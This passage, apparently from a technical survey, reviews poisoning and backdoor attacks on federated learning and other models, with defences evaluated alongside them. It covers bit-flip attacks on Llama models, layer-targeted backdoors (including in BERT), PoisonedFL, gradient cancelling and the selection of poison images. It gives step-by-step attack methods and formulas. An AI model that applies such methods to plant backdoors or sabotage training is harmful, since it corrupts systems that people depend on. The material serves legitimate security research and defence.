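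For language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, one flip usually brought accuracy below chance. On Llama-3-8B, a single flip reduced accuracy to 0% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. A score that far below chance suggests the model had stopped producing usable answers. Ranking by gradient alone took three flips to reach 0%, or seven to reach 7% when the weights had to stay within their normal range.

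These are the best results from three runs, and the attacker had full access to the model. But they show that protecting only the most sensitive component is not enough. When Guo and colleagues excluded the part of Llama-3.1-8B with the most critical bits, they still found 18 bits elsewhere that could each ruin the model if flipped. *BitFlipScope* (2025) proposes a way to locate and repair such damage.

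### Using the same ranking as a defence

A server can also rank parameters, to look for clients whose updates treat the wrong ones as important. Han, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, score each parameter n of a client's model by

p[n] = |Δ[n] · θ[n]|

where Δ[n] = the change that the client made and θ[n] = the parameter's value after training. A parameter scores highly if it is large and the client also changed it a lot.

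Han and colleagues found that honest training mostly reshuffles the middle of this ranking. Parameters near the top and bottom tend to keep their places, even when clients hold different kinds of data. Poisoned training disturbs both ends more. Their defence, FedCPA, has three steps:

1. For each client, list the top 1% and the bottom 1% of parameters.
2. Compare these lists between clients, and with the previous global model, by how much they overlap and how similarly they rank the parameters they share.
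3. Give clients with unusual lists less weight in the average, or none.

Overlap is the number of parameters in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them. If one client's top list is {1, 4} and another's is {1, 3}, the overlap is 1/3.

In the main tests, 4 of 20 clients were malicious and tried to insert a backdoor. When these clients poisoned half of their data, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 71.0% without a defence, 51.4% with the best rival defence and 21.9% with FedCPA. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the rates were 96.6%, 74.6% and 43.2%, and FedCPA also reduced ordinary accuracy from 39.5% to 30.1%. When the malicious clients poisoned 80% of their data, ASR on TinyImageNet with FedCPA fell to 4.8% with almost no loss of accuracy, apparently because the malicious updates were easier to recognise.

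FedCPA had a smaller advantage against untargeted attacks. When malicious clients randomised all their labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.8% without a defence, 74.4% with FedCPA and 73.0% with Multi-Krum.

The list of least important parameters was more informative than the list of most important ones. On CIFAR-10, with 80% of the malicious clients' data poisoned, the attack success rate was 12.5% with both lists, 18.9% without the top list and 36.8% without the bottom one. Han and colleagues conclude that poisoning uses parameters that ordinary training leaves idle.

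FedCPA is a less natural defence against Neurotoxin than it might seem. Neurotoxin avoids the most active few percent of coordinates and does not seek out the least active ones, though it is commonly misread that way. The backdoor tests described here also used an ordinary patch trigger, with no attempt to avoid particular coordinates.

In principle, FedCPA should be better suited to the version of FedPerturb that greatly enlarges convolutional weights than to the version that alters ten biases. The enlarged weights would score highly and could displace up to half of the list of top-scoring parameters in ResNet-18, while ten biases would hardly change a list of many thousands.

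The defence is also sensitive to the length of the lists. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 12.5% with lists of 1% and 15.6% with lists of 2%, but 63.4% with lists of 0.5% and 51.6% with lists of 5%. With no defence, it was 50.9%. Han and colleagues suggest that short lists contain too little evidence, while long ones also pick up ordinary differences between clients' data. A server operator who doesn't know what attack to expect would find it hard to check that the length is right.

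FedCPA also requires the server to examine each client's update. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, which protects privacy by revealing only the combined update, so the server has no individual rankings to compare.

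## Choosing layers and subnetworks

An attacker could check whether a backdoor depends on a particular parameter by resetting that parameter to its clean value and testing the backdoor again. This is rarely practical for single parameters. ResNet-18, for example, has about 11 million of them, and resetting one usually makes no measurable difference. But *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counts only 62 layers in the same network, so an attacker can test every layer.

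### Why a few layers can hold a backdoor

The early layers of an image classifier respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and later layers combine these into objects. A trigger such as a small square consists of edges that the early layers already detect. Training on poisoned images therefore mainly has to connect those edges to the attacker's label, which can happen in the later layers.

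Other things that a network learns from bad data may be spread across more of the network. Maini and colleagues found in 2023 that networks do not memorise mislabelled examples in any particular layers. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that memorising many difficult examples takes more changes to the parameters than linking one trigger to one label.

### Layer substitution analysis

The method of Zhuang and colleagues swaps layers between a clean and a backdoored copy of the same model. A malicious client in federated learning can do this with its own data:

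1. Train the current shared model on clean data, then train a copy of the result on poisoned data.
2. Put one clean layer at a time into the backdoored model, and rank the layers by how far the attack success rate (ASR) drops.
3. Start again from the clean model and copy in backdoored layers, beginning with the top-ranked one, until the ASR reaches a chosen share of the backdoored model's. The main tests used 95%.

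The layers copied in step 3 are the backdoor-critical layers. Here is an invented example with four layers, in which the backdoored model has an ASR of 95% and the clean model 2%:

| Clean layer put into the backdoored model | ASR | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94% | 1 point |
| Layer 2 | 80% | 15 points |
| Layer 3 | 20% | 75 points |
| Layer 4 | 60% | 35 points |

The attacker needs an ASR of at least 90.25%, which is 95% of 95%. Copying layer 3 into the clean model raises its ASR from 2% to 55%. Adding layer 4 raises it to 91%, so the attacker stops there. The search takes six tests, while trying every combination of layers would take 15. A model with 62 layers has more than four billion billion combinations.

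Substitution is a causal test because the attacker changes a layer and observes the effect on the backdoor. The size of a weight or gradient only correlates with its importance to the backdoor. A layer can have large weights because the model uses them to process ordinary images, and resetting that layer might leave the backdoor intact.

The test can still misjudge which layers matter. If either of two layers is enough to produce the attacker's label, replacing only one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. A swapped layer also receives inputs from layers it did not train with, and this mismatch may cause some of the drop in ASR.

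### What the tests found

In a five-layer network, a single fully connected layer carried the backdoor. Replacing any other layer of the backdoored model with its clean version left the attack success rate unchanged, and copying this one layer into the clean model was enough to transfer the backdoor. The layer sizes listed in the paper imply that this layer holds about 98% of the network's parameters, so a single layer can make up most of a model.

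Larger networks had several critical layers, which varied with the trigger. In ResNet-18, about 9% of layers were critical for a fixed patch, compared with 41% for a trigger that varied from image to image. The final layer was critical for all three patch shapes tested. For a photo filter that alters the whole image, the critical layers were three convolutional layers and did not include the final one. The final layer was also not critical in two language models, BERT and DistilBERT.

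Server-side filters that judge each update as a whole often accept updates with only a few poisoned layers. To test whether the choice of layers also mattered, Zhuang and colleagues compared poisoning critical layers with poisoning the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers. The server's defense, FLAME, accepted nearly all updates of both kinds. On VGG-19, the attack success rate was 83.9% with critical layers and 3.4% with non-critical ones. On ResNet-18, the rates were 89.9% and 46.5%.

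The second result suggests that ResNet-18 can learn much of the backdoor in other layers. The attack also seems to work with a somewhat inaccurate list of critical layers, since the ASR stayed at roughly 80% when Zhuang and colleagues randomly removed up to 60% of them.

Without a filter, restricting the attack to a few layers can weaken it. On the five-layer network, when data differed between clients, ordinary poisoning of the whole model had an average attack success rate of 99.9%, while the layer attack averaged 78.8%.

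Critical layers also change during training. On ResNet-18, the attack success rate was 37.9% when the attacker identified them only in the first round, and about 95% when the attacker repeated the analysis every round.

### The Layer Smoothing Attack

In *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) keep the substitution analysis but address the mismatch between swapped layers. Their Layer Smoothing Attack copies the critical layers into the clean model and freezes everything else. It then trains the copied layers a little longer on poisoned data so that they adapt to the inputs they now receive.

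The attacker repeats the analysis only every few rounds. Foroughi and colleagues found that longer intervals made little difference, because the critical layers stayed much the same. This may be consistent with the earlier result, since updating the list of critical layers occasionally is very different from never updating it.

On ResNet-18 with plain averaging, the extra training raised the ASR from 84.8% to 96.7%. The gain was much smaller in some other settings, such as VGG-19 with FLAME, where the ASR rose from 92.5% to 93.0%. Foroughi and colleagues did not try the same extra training on randomly chosen layers, so it is unclear how much the result still depends on which layers are chosen.

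### Learning which layers to choose

Ranking layers one at a time ignores interactions between them, and a ranking from one round may not suit the next. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, address both problems with reinforcement learning. Each layer l has a probability pₗ of being in the poisoned set, which starts at or near one half. In each round of federated learning, the attacker follows these steps:

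1. Draw 50 sets of layers, including each layer with its current probability.
2. For each set, put those backdoored layers into the clean model and measure the ASR.
3. Raise the probabilities of layers that appear in the more successful sets and lower the others.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 ten times, then poison the layers whose probability is above a threshold.

The next round starts from the probabilities that the last one reached. Written out for one layer, step 3 is

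θₗ ← θₗ + η [Σₖ rₖ (sₖₗ − pₗ) − λ (1 − pₗ)]

where pₗ = σ(θₗ), sₖₗ = 1 if set k includes the layer and 0 otherwise, rₖ = the ASR of set k minus that of the fully backdoored model, η = the step size, and λ = a penalty that discourages large sets.

Suppose pₗ is 0.5 and the attacker draws only two sets. One includes the layer and falls 0.1 short of the fully backdoored model, and the other omits it and falls 0.7 short. The sum is then −0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.3, so without the penalty the layer's probability rises.

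The reward depends on the whole set of layers, so interactions between layers affect what the method learns. But the method still draws each layer independently. If layers 1 and 2 work only as a pair, and so do layers 3 and 4, its independent probabilities cannot represent choosing either one pair or the other. The method has to settle on one pair or mix layers from both.

The results depended heavily on the settings. On ResNet-18, the average ASR was 76% with no penalty, 91% with λ = 10 and 38% with λ = 20. Drawing 25 sets at a time instead of 50 reduced the average ASR from 91% to 47%.

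Yu and colleagues tried every pair of layers in ResNet-18. Over four tests, the best pairs averaged 92%, the same as POLAR, but the search took 789 seconds, compared with 327 for POLAR. In these tests, at least, there was little to gain from considering larger combinations of layers.

### How much the later methods improve

Both later papers reran the original layer attack for comparison, in nearly the same setting as Zhuang and colleagues. About one in ten clients was malicious, and clients held different kinds of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the ASR by the year of each paper:

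| Network and server rule | Original attack, 2023 | Original attack, 2025 | POLAR, 2025 | Original attack, 2026 | Layer Smoothing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain averaging | 89% | 90% | 91% | 85% | 97% |
| ResNet-18, FLAME | 90% | 93% | 93% | 82% | 97% |
| ResNet-18, Multi-Krum | 90% | 88% | 91% | 84% | 92% |
| VGG-19, plain averaging | 84% | 89% | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| VGG-19, FLAME | 61% | 60% | 76% | 93% | 93% |
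| VGG-19, Multi-Krum | 76% | 41% | 83% | 57% | 88% |

The original attack's results vary so much between papers that the improvements are hard to judge. On VGG-19 with Multi-Krum, POLAR beat the original attack by 42 points in the 2025 tests, but by only 7 points compared with the original attack's 2023 figure. The 2026 figures also come from best runs, while the others are averages.

POLAR had a clearer advantage against RLR, a defence that reverses the learning rate for parameters whose updates differ in direction between clients. Its average ASR was 91% on ResNet-18 and 89% on VGG-19, compared with 81% and 67% for the original attack. A higher ASR sometimes came with lower clean accuracy, which on VGG-19 with FLAME was 52% with POLAR and 63% with the original attack.

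### A narrow path through the network

An attacker can also select a small part of each of many layers. *Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for untargeted attacks. Its "pill" is a subnetwork with one neuron or channel in each layer, except in the last two, where it has one for each class.

The search starts from a random neuron in the first layer. In each following layer, it picks the neuron with the largest total weight on its connections from the neurons already chosen. If a chosen neuron connects to three neurons in the next layer with weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4, the search picks the third. The idea comes from research on pruning, which treats the weights largest in magnitude as the most important. The published rule adds up signed weights, however, so it ranks the −0.5 connection last.

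The attacker then applies an existing poisoning attack only to the pill and gradually cuts the pill's connections to the rest of the network. Unlike layer substitution, the search does not test whether the chosen parameters matter to the attack.

The table shows error rates on Fashion-MNIST when 10 of the 50 clients were malicious and all clients had similar data. Without an attack, the error was between 10% and 13%. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary attack and the second is for the same attack with the pill.

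| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Multi-Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipping | 94.3% → 66.7% | 11.4% → 11.5% | 10.8% → 76.4% | 13.6% → 52.3% |
| Trim | 24.3% → 61.8% | 10.9% → 57.6% | 13.9% → 63.8% | 17.4% → 45.3% |
| Krum | 11.6% → 73.5% | 10.9% → 15.5% | 18.9% → 71.5% | 17.2% → 57.8% |
| Min-Max | 18.3% → 70.2% | 11.0% → 30.3% | 43.1% → 66.8% | 18.3% → 51.4% |

The pill increased the error in 23 of the 28 combinations of attack and server rule, and the average increase over all 28 was 24 points. It reduced the damage from sign-flipping under plain averaging, where nothing stopped the ordinary attack from changing the whole model.

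Guo, Wang and colleagues also reversed the search to pick the neurons with the smallest total weights. The original search did better in 41 of 56 cases, so the ranking seems to help. But the path ranked least important worked at least as well in the other 15, so much of the benefit may come from concentrating the attack in any narrow path.

### Using critical layers for defence

If a backdoor is concentrated in a few layers, a server might find it by examining each layer separately. Zhuang and colleagues tested a version of Multi-Krum that filters updates layer by layer. The layer attack still had an attack success rate of 52% to 95%, depending on the network and on how similar the clients' data were. The poisoned final layer was easy to recognise, but the poisoned convolutional layers looked much like those from honest clients.

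*FedSurrogate*, published in May 2026, compares clients only on the layers where they disagree most. The server cannot use layer substitution because it does not know the trigger and so cannot measure the ASR. Instead, it gives each layer a score for disagreement:

d = the average of 1 − cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over all pairs of clients

where Δᵢ = client i's change to that layer. The defence then has three stages:

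1. Take the five layers with the highest scores, group the clients by their changes to those layers, and provisionally trust the largest group.
2. Compare clients over several rounds, to catch attackers in the trusted group and readmit honest clients from outside it.
3. For each client still under suspicion, replace the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client, and give the result less weight in the average.

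The third stage keeps what a wrongly suspected client has learned in its other layers. The paper describes the second stage inconsistently. It states that honest clients get high scores, but its rule readmits clients with low scores.

In the main tests, 4 of 20 clients were malicious and the clients held different kinds of data. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the ASR of an ordinary patch backdoor from 99.8% to 1.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.9%. FLAME stopped the backdoor about as well, but it wrongly flagged 32% of honest clients, compared with 9% for this defence. The ASR stayed below 2.1% on all four datasets, including tests with Neurotoxin. When clients had similar data, a simpler defence called AlignIns did about as well.

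The defence also worked against attacks that target particular layers. The layer attack of Zhuang and colleagues had an ASR of 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on CIFAR-100, and two further attacks, which the researchers designed with full knowledge of the defence, reached at most 2.5%. However, the layer attack raised the share of honest clients wrongly flagged on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%. The paper does not report the ASR of these three attacks without the defence, so it is unclear how strong they were.

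Disagreement between clients is only indirect evidence of poisoning, and it becomes less useful as attackers approach a majority. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, but rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%.

The researchers did not test the defence against the Layer Smoothing Attack, POLAR or the poison pill. The pill may be the hardest of the three to defend against, because it changes a small part of every layer and aims to raise the overall error, while the tests covered only backdoors. All the tests used image classifiers and small patch triggers, so they do not show whether five layers are enough when a more complex trigger affects many more layers.

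## Choosing a whole update or a target model first

Attackers who use masks or target specific layers corrupt only part of an update. Others corrupt every coordinate and choose the direction and length of the whole update. An attacker can also choose a harmful model first and then find training examples that lead to it.

### Direction and length

Suppose ten clients take part in a round of federated learning. Nine honest clients send roughly the same update h, the attacker sends −ah, and the server takes a plain average:

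(9h − ah) / 10

With a = 1, the malicious update has a normal length but points in the opposite direction. The average is 0.8h, so training is a fifth slower but still improves the model. With a = 9 training stops, and with a = 19 the average is −h, so the model gets worse as fast as it would have improved. But an update 19 times the normal length is easy to filter out.

*An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (Wang and Zuccon, 2023) describes an attack by Fang and colleagues in which the attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower each coordinate. The attacker then moves every coordinate the opposite way by the same amount, which depends on the server's aggregation rule.

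An attacker who knows nothing about the honest updates can send random noise. A random vector is almost at right angles to the honest update, so it does little harm unless it is very long. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, tested noise scaled up by a factor of a million on a classifier of handwritten digits. The noise raised the error from 2% to 90% under plain averaging, but Multi-Krum filtered it out and the error stayed below 3%.

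In the Min-Max attack, as Xie and colleagues define it, the malicious update's distance from any honest update cannot exceed the largest distance between two honest updates.

### A small shift in every coordinate

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker can do a lot of damage while staying within the normal spread of honest updates. Defences at the time assumed that a harmful update had to be far from the others. The attack sets each coordinate j to

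vⱼ = μⱼ + zσⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ = the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and z = the size of the shift. The attacker estimates μⱼ and σⱼ by first training honestly on the machines under their control. This works if all the machines, or workers, hold similar data.

Baruch and colleagues choose z for a server that takes the median of each coordinate. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are malicious and all send the same value. That value becomes the median if two honest workers send values even further out. In a normal distribution, 4% of values are more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4% of 50 is two, so the paper sets z to 1.75. This seems slightly too high, because only 26 of the workers are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one. If two of the 26 are to lie further out, z should be about 1.4. The experiments used a z of 1.5 or less, to allow for errors in the estimates.

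With a fifth of the workers malicious and z = 1, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum, relative to 59.6% without an attack. Plain averaging lost the least accuracy because it dilutes the shift to 0.2 standard deviations. Krum uses a single update undiluted, and it can select a malicious one because honest updates typically differ from the mean by about one standard deviation in each coordinate, so the malicious update is no further from the mean than they are. The malicious workers also send identical updates, which count as one another's nearest neighbours.

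The same idea can hide a backdoor. The attacker trains on images containing the trigger but penalises changes that are large compared with the spread of honest updates. With z = 0.2 and 24% of the workers malicious, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 81% to 95% of the time under the trimmed mean, Krum and a combination of the two, but 7% of the time under plain averaging.

### Keeping the same signs in every round

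*A Little Is Enough* was much less effective in a larger federated system. Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of them taking part in each round. The attack raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.7% to only 35.2% under the trimmed mean, even though the attacker could see every honest update.

Xie and colleagues think earlier attacks are weak because they choose each round's update afresh, so the effects cancel. Suppose an attack moves one coordinate by 1 in each of six rounds. If the signs vary, the total may be

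1 − 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0

whereas with a constant sign it is

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6

Over T rounds, a constant sign moves the coordinate by T, while random signs typically move it by about √T. After 100 rounds, the total is 100 with a constant sign and typically about 10 with random signs. If the sign has a 10% chance of flipping each round, the typical total over the same 100 rounds is about 29, and with a 40% chance it is about 12.

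Xie and colleagues measured flipping rates that fit this account. In the attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10% of coordinates changed sign from one round to the next during the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The rate later rose above 40% and the model recovered. In MPAF, an attack that pulls the model towards a randomly chosen one, the rate was always above 35%.

Cancellation is a less convincing explanation for the weakness of *A Little Is Enough* in Xie and colleagues' tests, because the attack adds a positive shift to every coordinate in every round. They report no flipping rate for it. Its weakness may have more to do with the size of the shift, since honest clients' updates also counteract any drift.

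Their own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random sign for each coordinate of the malicious update and keeps those signs in every round, changing only the sizes. The attacker compares successive global models to estimate how much honest clients are changing each coordinate, then scales the malicious update's coordinates in similar proportions. The attacker also checks whether the global model has moved in the direction of the chosen signs in more coordinates than chance would explain. If it hasn't, the server is probably discarding the malicious updates, so the attacker makes them smaller. The attack needs no training data or knowledge of the defence.

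The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90%:

| Server rule | No attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 34% | 35% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Multi-Krum | 35% | 35% | 45% | 35% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 35% | 35% | 49% | 68% | 90% |
| FLTrust | 35% | 34% | 34% | 34% | 89% |
| FLAME | 38% | 35% | 37% | 37% | 80% |

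Across five datasets and eight defences, PoisonedFL did more damage than any of the seven rival attacks in 32 of 40 cases. Its weakest result was against FLAME on a dataset of customer purchases, where the error rose from 12% to 28%. With 5% as many fake clients as honest ones, it still defeated every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

The particular signs the attacker draws make little difference. Xie and colleagues tried six random sign patterns on CIFAR-10, and all of them produced an error between 81% and 87% under FLAME. Almost any direction ruins a network if the parameters move far enough along it. The relative sizes of the coordinates matter more, since making them all equal made the attack much weaker against Multi-Krum and FLTrust.

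A server can also look for fake clients by checking for signs that never change, since honest clients' signs change from round to round. This identified the fake clients accurately until the attacker began flipping a small share of the signs at random, which hardly weakened the attack. Shrinking the model's total change to a normal length helped a little, but the error stayed high because the change was still in the wrong direction. Fake clients are harder to create when the participants are verified institutions, such as banks or hospitals.

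### Working near the edge of what a defence accepts

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, treat every defence as a boundary around trusted updates. A hard boundary excludes everything outside it. A soft boundary gives updates less weight the more suspicious they look, and a semi-soft one reduces the weight of updates with particular suspicious features. The attacker starts from a plausible update near the estimated boundary and changes its direction slightly. The server accepts the altered update, which shifts the model, and the next round starts from the shifted model.

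The paper compares this attack with six earlier ones against 13 aggregation rules. The table shows some of the error rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Server rule | Best of six earlier attacks | Boundary-adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 27% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 74% | 90% |
| DnC | 57% | 85% |
| SignGuard | 89% | 79% |
| Multi-Krum | 90% | 46% |
| RoseAgg | 44% | 20% |
| FLAME | 77% | 18% |

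The attack made the model no better than guessing under seven of the 13 rules. Under FLAME and RoseAgg, however, the error was only two or three points higher than with random noise, and the attack was also weak against both on the other two datasets. A general description of boundaries therefore does not seem enough to defeat every defence. Zhao, Shi and colleagues did not compare the attack with PoisonedFL, although PoisonedFL also relies on small shifts that build up over many rounds.

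### Starting from a harmful model

All these attackers choose an update without first choosing the model it should produce. An attacker who controls only training data can instead start by choosing a target model. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) works out which models an attacker can reach by adding data, and how much data it takes.

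Training can settle at parameters w only if the average gradient there is zero. Let g be the average gradient of the clean examples at w, p the average gradient of the poisoned ones, and ε the number of poisoned examples per clean example. The attacker needs

g + εp = 0

so the poisoned gradients have to cancel the clean ones. The theory of label flipping uses a similar condition, but there the attacker has to choose from a fixed list of flips. Here the attacker can create new examples.

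Estimating a mean is the simplest case. The loss for a data point x is ½(w − x)² and its gradient is w − x. If the clean points have mean c and the poisoned points have mean q, the condition becomes

(w − c) + ε(w − q) = 0, so q = w + (w − c) / ε

Suppose there are 100 clean points with a mean of 10, and the attacker wants the estimate to be 12. With five poisoned points, ε = 5/100 = 0.05, and their mean has to be 12 + 2/0.05 = 52. A single poisoned point would have to be 212. A smaller ε only requires more extreme values, so there is no minimum ε below which the attack fails.

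Now suppose the system rejects any value above 20. The attacker can do no better than to set every poisoned point to 20, which gives

ε ≥ (12 − 10) / (20 − 12) = 0.25

The attacker now needs at least 25 poisoned points, or a fifth of the combined data. No number of points can raise the estimate to 20.

Least-squares regression also has no minimum if the attacker can use any values. Classifiers do have one, even without limits on the values. To keep a logistic regression model at w, the attacker needs examples that support w, which means examples that w already classifies correctly. The pull of such an example in the direction of w is

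t / (1 + eᵗ)

where t = the margin by which w gets the example right. Moving the example further from the boundary increases t, but the model also becomes more confident about it, so its gradient fades. The pull therefore never exceeds about 0.28. The least poison that can hold the model at w, known as the reachability threshold, is

τ = w·g / 0.28

or zero if w·g is negative, which means that the clean data already pull towards w. If w·g is 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Lu and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that two distinct poisoned points, repeated often enough, can usually reach any model that is reachable at all. In that case the number of poisoned examples matters more than their variety.

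### Gradient cancelling in practice

The attack that Lu and colleagues test, gradient cancelling, begins by altering a trained model's parameters directly to obtain a harmful target. It then adjusts the inputs of the poisoned examples, leaving their labels alone, until g + εp is as close to zero as possible. The victim trains on the combined data. An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), reports these falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

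| Model | Target model | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 1.15 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 1.29 |

At ε = 0.03, the better of two rival attacks lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 6 points, less than half as much as gradient cancelling.

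A poisoning budget below τ can still do serious damage. Logistic regression lost 64 points with less than a tenth of the poison needed to reach the target, because τ applies to one exact set of parameters and other models nearby may be almost as bad. For classifiers with more than two classes, the table's τ is a rule of thumb, and the minimum that Lu and colleagues can prove for these ten-class problems is about a quarter as large. For neural networks, as with label flips, meeting the condition does not guarantee that training ends at the target.

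Limits on the poison's values matter here, as they did for the mean. When Lu and colleagues kept the poisoned images within the range of the clean data, the drop in logistic regression's accuracy at ε = 0.1 shrank from 63.8 points to 26.8. The limited poison was harder to remove, though. Sever, a defence that discards examples with unusual gradients, recovered 4.0 points of accuracy against the unlimited attack but only 1.2 against the limited one.

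### Turning malicious gradients into images

A client who sends updates can submit any vector, while someone who supplies images is limited to the gradients that images can produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so most vectors probably don't match the gradient of any image. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how much this restricts the attacker.

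The attack uses a technique from privacy research, where an eavesdropper reconstructs a private training image from the gradient it produced. At each training step, the attacker computes a malicious gradient, then adjusts a set of images until their average gradient is as close to it as possible. The images join that step's batch. Unlike in the privacy setting, where the private image is certain to match the gradient, there may be no set of images that matches the malicious gradient exactly.

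The attacker tried three kinds of malicious gradient. The first reverses training, the second is at right angles to the honest gradient and is meant to stall training, and the third is an adaptive version of *A Little Is Enough*. With plain gradient descent and averaging, all three reduced a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, the same as random guessing, when the attacker submitted 1% of the gradients directly. When the attacker had to submit images instead, the first two only slowed training slightly, but the third ruined the model in three of four runs with 1% poison, using only valid pixel values.

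This is the first case Bouaziz and colleagues know of in which data poisoning alone reduced a neural network to guessing with a small share of poison. It depends on strong assumptions. The attacker sees the current parameters at every step, knows the training algorithm, has other data from the same source and can insert new images into every batch. The 1% is therefore a share of each batch, with images made for that step, whereas in ordinary data poisoning, as in the tests of gradient cancelling, the attacker prepares one set of examples before training starts. Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now and use it to give both kinds of attacker the same opportunities.

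The reachability threshold does not rule out this result because it only limits which parameters a model can converge to when trained on a fixed dataset. This attacker changes the data at every step and only has to keep the model from converging to useful parameters.

Even when attackers had equal opportunities to corrupt data and updates, corrupting updates remained more powerful. The difference was clearest with Adam, which rescales each step and so makes training less likely to diverge. Malicious gradients still reduced accuracy to 10% with a 1% share. Images made to imitate those gradients lowered the best accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%, and to 62.1% when they made up a fifth of each batch. The images also increased the number of passes over the data that the model needed to reach its best accuracy, from four to 22.

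Filtering with Multi-Krum gave only partial protection. With 5% poison, it accepted about 91% of the images based on *A Little Is Enough*, but almost none of those meant to reverse training. The accepted images did not always ruin the model, and Multi-Krum made it more robust overall. The attack was also weaker when every poisoned image had to stay close to a real one, as would be necessary if people inspected the data.

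## How the selection methods compare

Nearly every selection rule comes from a paper with its own triggers, budgets and training settings, so the published gains are hard to compare. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues tested seven rules under the same conditions while evaluating DFCS.

### Seven rules under one protocol

Each rule had the same candidates, target class, trigger and poison budget, and the victim always trained a ResNet-18 in the same way. The tests used CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette (ten classes that are easy to tell apart). On each dataset, the attacker used either a small patch or an image blended over the whole picture as the trigger, and relabelled the poisoned images. The attacker could poison only 20 images on CIFAR-10, 23 or 94 on Imagenette, and 100 or 150 on Tiny-ImageNet.

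The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as the mean of five runs, with the standard deviation. The average covers all six combinations of dataset and trigger. Selection time excludes the victim's training.

| Rule | Images it favours | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, blended | Imagenette, patch | Average ASR | Selection time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 81.2 ± 2.3% | 87.3 ± 4.4% | 68.3 ± 14.7% | 83.4% | under 1 s |
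| FUS | Often forgotten | 86.1 ± 3.9% | 88.4 ± 3.4% | 78.7 ± 5.7% | 87.6% | 3,542 s |
| RD | Far from the target label | 91.1 ± 4.1% | 92.8 ± 1.4% | 87.4 ± 3.2% | 91.1% | 354 s |
| PFS | Little changed by the trigger | 85.7 ± 4.4% | 93.7 ± 0.6% | 83.4 ± 5.0% | 88.2% | 43 s |
| High-frequency energy | Rated by fine detail | 84.3 ± 3.9% | 88.5 ± 2.4% | 84.5 ± 3.8% | 87.8% | 2 s |
| IFS | Influential, from every class | 86.2 ± 5.5% | 89.4 ± 1.4% | 85.4 ± 4.4% | 89.1% | 2,828 s |
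| DFCS | Typical, from across the pool | 98.3 ± 0.7% | 96.4 ± 1.0% | 96.1 ± 1.7% | 96.3% | 21 s |

DFCS came first in all six settings, beating the best rival by an average of 4.6 points. Each setting's result is an average of only five runs, and some leads are more certain than others. The 7.3-point lead over RD in the first column is almost four times its standard error, the typical error in a difference between two such averages. The narrowest lead, 2.4 points over FUS with the blended trigger on Imagenette, is less than one and a half times its standard error. The order of the other rules is even less certain. In the first column, FUS, PFS and IFS are within half a point of one another, while each rule's runs typically varied by about four or five points.

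Slower selection rules did not reliably work better. Ranking images by high-frequency energy took two seconds and gave about the same average attack success rate as FUS, which took an hour. On Tiny-ImageNet, IFS took almost six hours, compared with 47 seconds for DFCS.

Someone who poisons one dataset once may not mind spending an hour, but could use the same computation to try random sets. With ten training runs, as many as FUS originally used, the best random set would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For the patch, that would be roughly 85% on CIFAR-10, close to FUS, and 91% on Imagenette, well above FUS. This estimate overstates how well random choice would do, because part of the variation comes from the training run and would not carry over to the victim's model.

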